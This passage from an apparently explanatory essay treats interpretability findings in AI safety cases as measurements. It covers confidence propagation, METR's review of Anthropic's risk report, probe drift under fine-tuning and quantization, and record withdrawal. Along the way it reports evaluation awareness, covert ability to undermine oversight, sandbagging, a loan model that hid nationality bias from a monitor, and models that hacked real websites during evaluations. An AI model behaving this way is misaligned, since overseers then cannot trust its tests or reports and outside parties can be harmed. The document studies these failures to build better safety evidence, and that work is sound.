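For the removal link, the cases could be model organisms. If the method revealed the planted behaviour in 10 of 20 organisms, the opinion (b, d, u) would be about (0.45, 0.45, 0.09). If nobody had tried the method on any organisms, the opinion would be (0, 0, 1). With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions give a probability of 0.50, but the first team probably needs a better method, while the second needs to run the experiment.

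Each inference has two further opinions, one on the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. These have the same role as the 98% and 60% in the four-link example. The developer has to state how strongly a result supports the next claim, instead of leaving it implicit in an arrow on a diagram.

Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with a small argument containing three pieces of evidence. They give every inference an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05) if its premise is true and complete disbelief if the premise is false.

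| Opinion on the evidence | Belief in top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial belief | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Complete belief | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

Even with complete belief in the evidence, the inferences leave an uncertainty of 0.14. Assigning complete disbelief to the conclusion whenever a premise fails is cautious. In the four-link example, it would replace the 60% with zero and lower the conclusion's probability from 0.78 to 0.47. The lower figure is useful for judging how far the argument alone supports the conclusion, but it is too low as an estimate of the probability that the model will keep refusing.

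Disbelief and uncertainty are easy to mix up even in this notation. When Herd and colleagues test how an assumption affects the top claim, they label one case "full uncertainty" but give it the values (0, 1, 0), which mean complete disbelief.

A team can treat an assumption about context, such as how people will use the model, in two ways. It can keep the assumption as a condition on every later claim, or combine the opinion on the assumption with the claim once and mark the assumption as used. In the four-link example, the team could make the carry-over link a condition and report a probability of 0.60 that the other three links hold, for use that resembles the experiment. Or it could multiply by the carry-over link's 0.80 and report 0.48 without the condition. Marking the assumption as used prevents someone from multiplying by 0.80 again later, which would wrongly lower the figure to 0.38.

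The method combines multiple pieces of evidence about one claim differently depending on whether the evidence overlaps. Suppose two experiments each yield an opinion of (0.8, 0, 0.2). *Cumulative fusion*, for independent evidence, combines them into (0.89, 0, 0.11). *Averaging fusion*, for dependent evidence, leaves the opinion at (0.8, 0, 0.2) because the second experiment adds nothing.

Most interpretability evidence probably falls between these cases. For example, two steering runs may share a model, a set of labels and a judge but use different prompts. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that results relying on the same dataset or AI model often violate the independence assumption, and they leave a systematic treatment to future work. Until one exists, a team can calculate the result both ways and report the difference.

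### The case against a single number

Safety engineers have long argued about whether such calculations are worth doing. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway studied the available methods and concluded that they "require further validation" before anyone should rely on them for critical systems. Proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases, and some methods gave implausible results. In separate interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single value.

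Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies numbers only to arguments that have already passed a check for soundness, and that its rules are conservative. The soundness check is a useful safeguard. Adding the doubts allows for the worst case of dependence between the links, but it doesn't correct for overconfidence in the links themselves. If the true chance of removal in the four-link example were 0.40 instead of 0.70, the worst case would be 0.05, not the calculated 0.35.

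They also concede that the absolute values mean little, and recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and decide where to spend effort. The four-link example supports this use. Removal is the weakest link whether we multiply the confidences or add up the doubts, and it would still be the weakest if every confidence were several points too high. But a developer who accepts this reply can't also cite a calculated 95% as a reason to release a model.

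Barrett and colleagues tried to make the confidences more reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability, compare their reasoning and revise their answers. They used language models instead of experts. Other people can rerun this procedure, but the models may all make the same mistakes.

Defeaters express doubt without requiring a number. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, which the refusal argument can illustrate.

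| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Refusals of clearly harmful requests drop to 80% in a limited release |
| Undermining | The evidence | The labeller counted every multiple-choice prompt as a test |
| Undercutting | The inference | A newly trained probe still reads recognition of a test after the subtraction |

The team can use an objection like the last one to choose its next experiment. Just lowering the confidence in removal from 0.70 to 0.60 would hide the objection. If the team can't answer a defeater, it has to repair the argument or withdraw the claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company help search for defeaters. Developers can then rank the defeaters by how much they affect the argument's logic and confidence, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to resolve.

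Another alternative is to use pass-or-fail gates, where the developer decides in advance which checks each link must pass and keeps the finding out of the safety case if any link fails. For removal, the checks could be that a newly trained probe no longer detects recognition and that the same intervention reveals the planted behaviour in a model organism. Reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a result passed these checks than on whether it should get 0.70 or 0.80.

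Gates also prevent high confidence elsewhere from compensating for a weak link. If the gate in the four-link example were a confidence of 0.90, removal and carry-over would both fail, and the conclusion's 0.78 wouldn't change that. But gates don't account for the doubt left in links that pass. Four links that each just reach 0.90 have a product of 0.66 and a worst case of 0.60. A developer could apply the gates first and then calculate the remaining doubt, which is roughly the order used in Assurance 2.0.

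### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes eight main claims, with confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

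Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It gives four reasons, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are independent enough to strengthen each other. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones are both good evidence only if it would have noticed hidden misalignment. Anthropic does allow for some error in its reasoning. According to thezvi, the claims together imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rates the risk as low rather than very low because of the added uncertainty.

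thezvi also offers what amounts to a defeater for the claim that Anthropic would notice. In 141,006 evaluation runs, its models had internet access that nobody intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Interpretability evidence supports lower-level claims in such arguments rather than the top claim directly. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists exploratory interpretability work under the claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, along with entries on evaluation awareness, faithful reasoning and exercises with model organisms. Evaluation awareness is also a stated limitation of the August argument, and thezvi finds some reassurance about it in "NLA evidence", presumably from natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Steering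 experiments like those in the system cards could serve the same purpose. But an assessment that the model can't undermine is only one of several reasons to believe the risk is low.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

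METR therefore agreed mainly for reasons other than the interpretability evidence. Reviewers can judge most capability limits from how models perform on tasks, without a probe or a steering vector. In terms of the four-link example, METR's confidence came largely from the "otherwise" figure, the chance that the conclusion is true even if the developer's argument fails. A developer that cited the review as support for its alignment evidence would be misreading the review.

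The review's scope also limits what it could establish about any interpretability finding. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with only a written report can check whether its claims follow from each other, but they can't recompute a direction or run another control.

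In other reviews, METR has judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, it agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

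Outside reviewers could do this more easily if developers stated their claims more precisely. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step in that direction, but one reader could take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% and another could take it to mean 15%.

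Agreement based on a model's limited capabilities may not last as models improve. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to need stronger arguments than inability. Developers would first have to argue that they can control a capable model, and later that they can trust it. Interpretability findings are most relevant to the argument from trust. If a link in the chain of analyses failed there, it would be harder to offset the failure with evidence that the model is too weak to do serious damage.

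## Recording status and withdrawing it

A safety case may stay in use for months after the experiments it cites. In that time, the developer may retrain or compress the model, and other researchers may test the same direction and get a different result. To keep the case up to date, a team needs to record which tests each direction has passed and which claims depend on that direction.

### What metrologists record

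NIST's *SOP 1 Calibration Certificate Preparation* (2019) requires a laboratory's calibration certificate to contain or refer to all the information needed to justify the reported results. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, this information includes the uncertainty, the environmental conditions that influence the result, and a statement of how the result is traceable. *7.8.4 Specific Requirements for Calibration Certificates*, which restates the relevant clause, also lists any available results from before and after an adjustment.

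In *Provenance in the Context of Metrological Traceability*, White (2025) proposes using PROV, a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), to record a result's history in a form that software can follow. PROV describes *entities* (such as an instrument, a data file or a result), *activities* (such as a calibration) and *agents* (the people, organisations or software responsible). Standard relations connect them. For example, an activity "used" an entity, and a result "was generated by" an activity.

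White's main example is a gauge block, a block of precisely known length, which Canada's measurement institute calibrated with lasers. The record includes the method and the three lasers, each with its own dated calibration report. It also lists the temperature of the block, and the temperature, humidity and pressure of the air, which affect the lasers' wavelengths. The measured length is 2 nm above the nominal 7 mm, with an expanded uncertainty of 31 nm. If one laser's report later proved wrong, the institute could search for every result that used that laser.

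For a concept direction, the entities would include the model snapshot, the prompts, the labels and the vector. White points out that a certificate's history, such as who signed it, isn't enough to support traceability, because the record must also cover how the result came about. OIML (2025), the international body for legal metrology, distinguishes "trackability", the ability to reconstruct where data came from, from traceability to a primary reference. A team can document every step in computing a direction for evaluation awareness and still have no accepted standard to compare the direction with.

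*Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) notes that people further down a chain usually can't see the details of earlier steps. In metrology, they rely partly on accreditation, for which outsiders regularly assess each laboratory. Interpretability has no such scheme, so its records need to contain more detail. The paper also describes how an institute checks that its primary standard remains stable by repeatedly measuring the same object with that standard and a separate control standard. An interpretability team could similarly recompute a direction's activations on a fixed set of prompts and compare them with stored values.

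### A record for one direction

The following record is for an invented direction, T-12. It adds the numerical precision, software, intended use and dependent claims to the minimal validation record described earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | T-12, version 1, with a checksum for the vector file |
| Model | Snapshot of 3 March |
| Location | Residual stream after layer 20, last token of the prompt |
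| Precision and software | 16-bit weights; inference library version 4.1 |
| Method and data | Difference of means over 600 prompt pairs |
| Labels | Two staff members, who disagreed on 4% of a shared sample |
| Results | AUROC 0.93 on 400 new prompts; 0.88 with new templates |
| Nulls and baselines | Shuffled labels, at most 0.58 in 200 runs; prompt length alone, 0.61 |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; conversations of several turns; unrelated differences in style |
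| Intended use | Sorting English prompts into test-like and ordinary |
| Dependent claims | Two steering results, two audit findings, one safety-case claim |
| Contacts | Owner of the vector and owner of each dependent claim |

The "not tested" row prevents later readers from assuming that an unmentioned check was passed. T-12's intended use is narrower than the claims people will want to make. Anyone who cites it as a measure of whether the model recognises a test is going beyond that use and needs further evidence.

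Related fields already use structured records. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes one for measures of explanation quality and reports finding no existing documentation standard for them. Its card requires researchers to name every property a measure is supposed to capture and to state whether they tested it on proxy tasks, with users, or with experts in the setting where people will use it. *Workflow Cards* (2026) uses provenance data to summarize how a workflow ran, including details that model cards and data cards leave out. Teams will probably make fewer mistakes if they generate the record from the code that ran the experiment than if they fill it in from memory.

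### The proposal for auditable interpretability

Lan and colleagues want such records to stay open to challenge after publication. They propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms of single plots or metrics, much of which is now scattered across forums and chat servers. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, which anyone could dispute with evidence. Contributors would build a public portfolio of reviews, which is meant to give them a reason to do work that rarely leads to a paper.

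Under the procedure, auditors first define the behaviour under study, then fix the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation set. In a hypothetical example, researchers claim to have found the components a medical model uses to flag urgent cases. The auditors reproduce the plots but reject the conclusion, because the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". That probability can rise without changing the decision. If "urgent" goes from 10% to 15% while "non-urgent" goes from 20% to 30%, "non-urgent" is still twice as likely. A complete record of the metric lets others find this mistake.

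The platform would also show the dependencies between claims as a graph. If an assumption turned out false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as very dubious and alert everyone following those claims. Language models could help trace long chains, with people checking their work.

Lan and colleagues answer five objections:

1. *Practical success is enough.* They reply that someone still has to define success. Yuan and Vlachos's vector supports them, since it raised accuracy on contradiction problems to 100% by making the model say "contradiction".
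2. *Standards discourage new methods.* They want only minimal requirements, each with a justification, and would drop any that proved arbitrary.
3. *Good practice is hard to define.* Where no threshold suits every case, the guidelines would ask for representative tests and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty.
4. *It is too early.* They propose starting with drafts, because a larger and more varied body of work would be harder to organise later.
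5. *Methods change too quickly.* They expect general approaches such as steering to last, even if particular techniques don't.

The third reply leaves the most unresolved, because an auditor who must accept or reject a finding needs some threshold. The fifth is reasonable for methods but less so for results, since a direction may need retesting whenever the model changes. The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on attracting active users.

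### What should reopen a record

Further training is the best-documented reason to reopen a record. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some updates *quantized* the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

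| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The cases are not fully independent, because each setting contributes five probes trained on overlapping samples. Still, the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for unsafe requests.

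A monitor's record should include its performance at the threshold in use, because detection there can drop sharply even when AUROC barely changes. For the high-stakes probe, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of true cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found larger losses for a similar probe that detects unsafe requests. After fine-tuning on refusals, ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 AUROC points on average in two Qwen models, one of which Duan had also tested. A team shouldn't assume that one refusal probe will survive because another did. Quantization alone lowered AUROC by at most 4 points. Bakker and Louizos reduced the losses by representing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, across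 several layers. Probes trained on these angles lost about 1 point or less in the larger model and 3 to 4 in the smaller one.

Duan also found that the information usually survives fine-tuning even when the old probe no longer detects it well. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A repair that needs no new labels worked in all 111 cases where the old probe needed repair. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a map from the updated model's activations to the original model's, and applies the old probe to the result. The success criterion was lenient, requiring only half the lost AUROC to be regained, but the two most fragile probes recovered nearly completely.

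The repaired probe needs a new record. Its score on an activation a is

w · (Aa) = (Aᵀw) · a

so in the updated model it reads the direction Aᵀw instead of w. Steering results obtained with w don't carry over to the new direction, and a good repaired AUROC says nothing about how either vector would steer the updated model.

Quantization does little harm to directions, but it can change a model's behaviour. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) recomputed steering vectors after quantization and found cosine similarities with the originals of 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 with NF4, a 4-bit format. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), steering still removed 88–92% of a model's toxicity after quantization, with or without refitting the intervention. But *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights changed the most likely next token at 8–13% of positions, although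 benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.43 percentage points on average. In the capitulation study, lower precision changed about one label in ten.

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) show how far an audited rate can move. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number sequences written by a copy of the model that they had told to prefer pandas. The trained model picked up the preference, although the sequences never mentioned pandas. They then asked it for its favourite animal and compared the probability it gave "panda" with the probability given by controls trained on neutral sequences.

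| Weights | Trained models | Controls | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53–56% | 17% | 36–39 |
| 4-bit, HQQ method | 61–67% | 17% | 44–50 |
| 4-bit, NF4 method | 28–30% | 18% | 10–11 |

The two 4-bit methods had rounding errors of almost the same size, and both kept over 99% of the weight change from training. Shuffling the HQQ errors among nearby weights, without changing their sizes, left the preference at between 0.2 and 1.6 times its 16-bit strength. The difference therefore came from which weights the errors fell on, which an auditor couldn't have predicted from the number of bits. Models that learned the preference from text about pandas hardly changed, so this instability may be limited to some ways of acquiring a trait. Although Masud and Shefa tested only one preference in one model, an auditor can avoid the problem by measuring behaviour on the exact weights the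 developer will release.

These results suggest different checks for different events:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Further training | The probe, the steering effects and the audited behaviour |
| Change of precision | Steering effects and audited behaviour in full; the probe on a small sample |
| New inference software | Stored activations and outputs on fixed prompts; more if they differ |
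| New kind of input | Every claim that someone wants to extend to it |
| Failed replication or new null | The claim it contradicts, then the claims that need that one |

There is less evidence on software. Duan found almost no difference between running a LoRA adapter separately and merging it into the weights, but this is only one kind of software change. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, and recommends using the predictions to decide what to test first, not to skip the tests.

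### A worked withdrawal

Suppose another team tests T-12 against a new null. The team computes 200 directions from differences in style that have nothing to do with testing, such as the difference between quizzes and letters. Of these directions, 31 separate test-like from ordinary prompts at least as well as T-12 does, so p = 32/201, or 0.16. This means T-12 may reflect only style.

The owner of T-12 looks up the claims that depend on it.

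| | Claim | Needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T-12 separates the two groups of prompts | Held-out test | Stands |
| 2 | T-12 reads recognition of a test | 1 and the nulls | Suspended |
| 3 | Subtracting T-12 did not measurably change refusals | Steering experiment | Stands |
| 4 | Subtracting T-12 removed recognition of a test | 2 and 3's experiment | Suspended |
| 5 | Refusals do not depend on recognising a test | 3 and 4 | Suspended |
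| 6 | The model refuses as often on requests it takes for ordinary use | 2, because T-12 selected the requests | Suspended |
| 7 | Telling the model that it is in a test hardly changes refusals | Separate experiment | Stands |
| 8 | Refusals will continue after release | Any of 5, 6 and 7, plus ordinary tests | Under review |

The AUROC and the measured refusal rates are still correct, so the owner suspends the conclusions drawn from them but keeps the measurements. The finding about ordinary use depends on T-12 because the team used it to choose the requests. This finding is the easiest to miss, since it involves no steering and might look like separate evidence. A list of citations might not show the dependence, but a provenance record that links each dataset to the tools that produced it would.

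PROV can record that one result came from another, but to produce the last column, the team also has to state whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one. Without that information, Lan and colleagues' automatic alert would mark the safety-case claim as very dubious even though the separate experiment still supports it.

The developer then has to recalculate its confidence. Suppose ordinary tests gave the safety-case claim odds of 3 to 1, and the developer had judged that claims 5, 6 and 7 multiplied those odds by 1.5, 1.3 and 2, giving 11.7 to 1, a probability of 0.92. Without the two suspended findings, the odds are 6 to 1, or 0.86. The probability doesn't fall further, because the failed null is no evidence that refusals do depend on recognising a test. If the developer had required 0.90 for release, it has to reconsider that decision. The original 0.92 was probably too high anyway,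 because it treated two findings that depended on the same direction as independent.

Calibration laboratories have a procedure for such cases. As *7.10 Nonconforming Work* restates ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must define who is responsible, stop work or withhold reports where the risk requires it, and analyse the effect on earlier results. It then decides whether the work is acceptable and, where necessary, notifies customers and recalls it. PJLA (2021), an accreditation body, describes the analysis of earlier results as "reverse traceability". For T-12, the procedure might look like this:

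1. The owner suspends the affected claims immediately and tells the owners of all the dependent claims, including those that stand.
2. Someone outside the original team checks the new null, which may itself be faulty.
3. If the null holds up, the owner withdraws the claim that T-12 reads recognition of a test. The auditor withdraws or rewrites the findings that needed it.
4. The developer revises the safety case and informs the people who approved the release, any outside reviewers, and any regulator that received the case.
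5. The owner publishes version 2 of the record and keeps version 1 available, marked as replaced.

The last step follows NIST's *Calibration Certificate Review Checklist* (2019), under which a new certificate has its own identifier and refers to the one it replaces. Readers of the old safety case can then find out why its conclusion changed. The developer should also post a public notice if it has published the vector or the finding, because the record can't list everyone who has used them.

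### Grades and scores

Most readers will want a summary of a record. One option is to grade each claim, for example as "decodable" or "causal on tested inputs". T-12 would keep its "decodable" grade after the withdrawal. It would never have been graded "causal" for refusals, because subtracting it had no measurable effect. A reader can see from a grade what kind of test a direction passed, but not how clearly it passed. In the capitulation study, a threshold of 0.70 put AUROCs of 0.710 and 0.678 in different classes, although the uncertainty in each was about as large as the gap between them. The grade "causal on tested inputs" also leaves out which inputs were tested and whether steering changed behaviour by 2 points or 50.

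People may also assume that grades are cumulative, with "causal" including every lower grade. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found directions that steer a model even though its output layer decodes nothing useful from them, so a direction should get each grade separately.

A single score preserves degrees of validation but doesn't show which tests produced it. Suppose one direction scores 0.9 for detection and 0.3 for steering, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but only the first would make a good monitor. If nobody has tested steering, whoever computes the score must count the missing test as zero or leave it out, and readers can't tell which. A score can also stay high after a withdrawal. If the new null were the only one of ten equally weighted checks that T-12 failed, its score would still be 0.9, even though that failure removed the basis for two audit findings.

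Lan and colleagues would let software calculate a claim's score from the claims it depends on, but only as a suggestion for people to check. This is reasonable because a sudden fall in the score can alert someone to reopen a record. For a safety case, a grade is more useful if it comes with the measured effect, the inputs, the model snapshot and the date, as in "causal on 1,000 English requests, snapshot of 3 March, refusals down 6 points".

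## Where the metrology model fails

A calibration laboratory's records and withdrawal procedures carry over to interpretability with few changes, because they depend on good bookkeeping more than on what the laboratory measures. Other parts of metrology rely on properties of weights and temperatures that concepts inside a language model don't share. Metrology already has good ways to handle some of these differences, but others require a different method.

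### Concepts without a reference standard

A laboratory can check its working weight against a better one, but a team has no better standard for checking its deception probe, because researchers don't agree on which cases count as deception. Smith and colleagues borrow levels of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively through the shape of its body, an opossum deceives by reflex when it plays dead, and a poker player deceives by bluffing. Of these, only the bluff counts as strategic deception, because the player does it to influence what an opponent believes.

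Smith and colleagues give an example of a hard case, a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may just have given it a habit. Although nobody disputes what the model did, Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether a deception detector should fire here.

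Metrologists call part of this problem *definitional uncertainty*, which JCGM defines as the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of a *measurand*, the quantity someone intends to measure. For example, sound travels through air at about 331 m/s at 0 °C and 343 m/s at 20 °C, so any value for "the speed of sound in air" is uncertain by several metres per second, however good the instrument. Adding the temperature to the definition removes most of this uncertainty. What remains is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity.

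Suppose 40 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive under one sensible definition and 120 are under another. The rate is then between 4% and 12%, and a better detector won't narrow the range. A team could enter this in its uncertainty budget as a standard uncertainty of 4/√3, or 2.3 percentage points, but it would do better to choose one definition and state it. Sometimes no definition is precise enough to choose. In the sandbagging experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two ways of labelling the same questions agreed on only 54% of them.

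### Checking the first thermometer

Every physical quantity once lacked a standard, and the philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how temperature got one. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book of that name, describes what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. A scientist who wants to measure a quantity X but can't observe it infers it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), but testing that law would require already knowing X.

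Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 °C but not in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing hot and cold water and calculating the temperature of the mixture, and mercury came closest to the calculated value. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

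In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if that type gives true temperatures. Mercury thermometers disagreed because the glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5 and 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. But a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C, so agreement within a type doesn't show that the type is correct.

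Interpretability teams run the same kind of test when they recompute a direction from new samples, and passing it has the same limit. Similarly, according to NYU's notes, Chang thought that early standards for very high temperatures were each poorly established and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other".

Chang's solution is gradual improvement, which he calls *epistemic iteration*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how it worked for temperature. People began with rough ways of ordering things from hot to cold. Early instruments made that ordering more precise, which helped scientists test theories of heat, and the better theories led to better instruments. The philosopher Eran Tal has studied how metrologists judge accuracy without knowing any true values. They check whether instruments that work in different ways support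 the same value, after allowing for each one's possible errors.

Agreement between instruments can still mislead if they share a bias, so they should differ as much as possible. For evaluation awareness, a team could compare a probe with the model's written reasoning and with its response to being told that it is in a test. Disagreement would be useful too, because it might show that "evaluation awareness" covers several things. But standardising temperature measurement took well over a century, and a developer with a release date can't wait that long.

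### Quantities defined by a procedure

Metrology also allows people to measure something before they agree on what it is. Under a note to JCGM's definition of traceability, the reference at the top of a chain can be a measurement procedure. CCQM (2019), the international committee for metrology in chemistry and biology, cites an ISO definition under which a documented and widely accepted procedure defines the quantity, and people may compare only results from that procedure. Examples include crude fibre in food, enzyme activity and extractable lead in soil. Even pH depends on a convention, because no thermodynamically valid method can measure the activity of hydrogen ions alone.

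CCQM requires international agreement on the procedure, a reference that stays stable over time, and a place at the top of a calibration hierarchy. Moisture in grain fails because national oven-drying methods vary widely. When a quantity fails these requirements, CCQM recommends defining it more narrowly. The Kjeldahl test for protein in food, for instance, measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the food, so CCQM would define the quantity as nitrogen. Calling the result protein can be dangerous. In 2008, Chinese suppliers added melamine, a toxic chemical rich in nitrogen, to diluted milk so it would pass protein tests.

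An interpretability team could likewise report a "T-12 score" instead of a measurement of evaluation awareness. That would be honest, but it wouldn't yet meet CCQM's conditions. No concept has a widely accepted procedure, and T-12 exists in only one model, so the stable reference would have to be the method for computing it: the prompts, the rule for choosing a layer and the calculation.

The narrower claim is also less useful. A safety case needs evidence about whether the model recognises a test, which a T-12 score alone doesn't provide. Defining the quantity by a procedure makes the measurement legitimate, but the team still has to justify treating the score as a measure of test recognition.

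### Links that change what is measured

Each link in the chain of weights compares one mass with another. An interpretability chain moves from how well a probe sorts prompts to how much an intervention changes behaviour, and then to a prediction about use after release. The law of propagation of uncertainty requires a sensitivity coefficient for each input, and steps of this kind have none. Raising a probe's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.95 doesn't change the effect of steering by any predictable amount.

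Ordinary measurements also convert one quantity into another. A mercury thermometer, for example, converts a length into a temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a step from an *indication*, the state of the instrument, to an *outcome*, a claim about the object. This step always relies on a model of the process. The model for one thermometer also holds for the next, but the corresponding model for steering, Δs ≈ α∇s · v, depends on the prompt and the later layers, so a team can't look up the answer for a new case.

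Psychologists can't observe attributes like anxiety directly, so they have a method for justifying such steps. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing it against a *nomological network*, the relations that a theory predicts between the attribute and other things. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) summarises two of the usual predictions, that a measure should correlate with related concepts (*convergent validity*) and remain distinct from nuisances (*discriminant validity*).

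Samuel Messick later treated validity as a judgement, based on many kinds of evidence, about what a score means. Kane turned this judgement into an explicit argument that goes from what a person did in a test to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision. Each step needs its own support, as each link does in an interpretability chain.

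Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't provide that support. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.8N

Under s₂, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.8, and the others score 0 or 0.8. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC, but rewriting only the sentence about food changes s₂ by 0.8.

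Real probes behave similarly. Klein trained them on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service matched 90% of the time. For the service probes in Qwen2.5-7B whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, editing only what a review said about the food moved the score by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service. In another test, changing a person's gender moved a "surgeon or nurse" score by 9–42% of the gap between the two occupations. Probes with a higher AUROC weren't reliably less sensitive to the nuisance variable.

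Breaking the correlation in the training data removed most of the systematic effect. When that wasn't possible, it usually helped to choose the probe that did best on cases where the target and the nuisance disagree. Klein's edits came mostly from language models, and the models that checked them agreed only poorly to moderately, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The tests also cover only nuisances that someone identified.

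*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a fuller validity argument to one direction. The models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. Sometimes the game announced the outcome three steps ahead. The researchers computed a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones and asked whether it represents how good or bad the outcome is.

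| Evidence | Prediction | Result in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | The direction works whether the game reports the score in digits or in words | It kept 87% of its above-chance AUROC |
| Discriminant | An earlier announcement makes no difference once the score is known | It kept 24% when moved from announced to unannounced outcomes |
| Nomological | The direction helps predict the points still to come | It supplied 3–4% of the explained variance, against a threshold of 10% |
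| Causal | Removing the direction weakens the effect of an announcement | The gap between good and bad announcements went from 0.313 to 0.303 |

Steering along the direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while eight control directions each changed at most 1%. Without the direction, announcements affected the model almost as much as before. Together, the tests support the claim that the direction is related to outcomes and can influence actions, but also depends on how the model learned of the outcome. From the steering result alone, a team might have reported the broader claim that the model has an internal sense of good and bad outcomes. Under some theories, an earlier announcement would matter, so the discriminant result is evidence only against the interpretation the researchers stated in advance.

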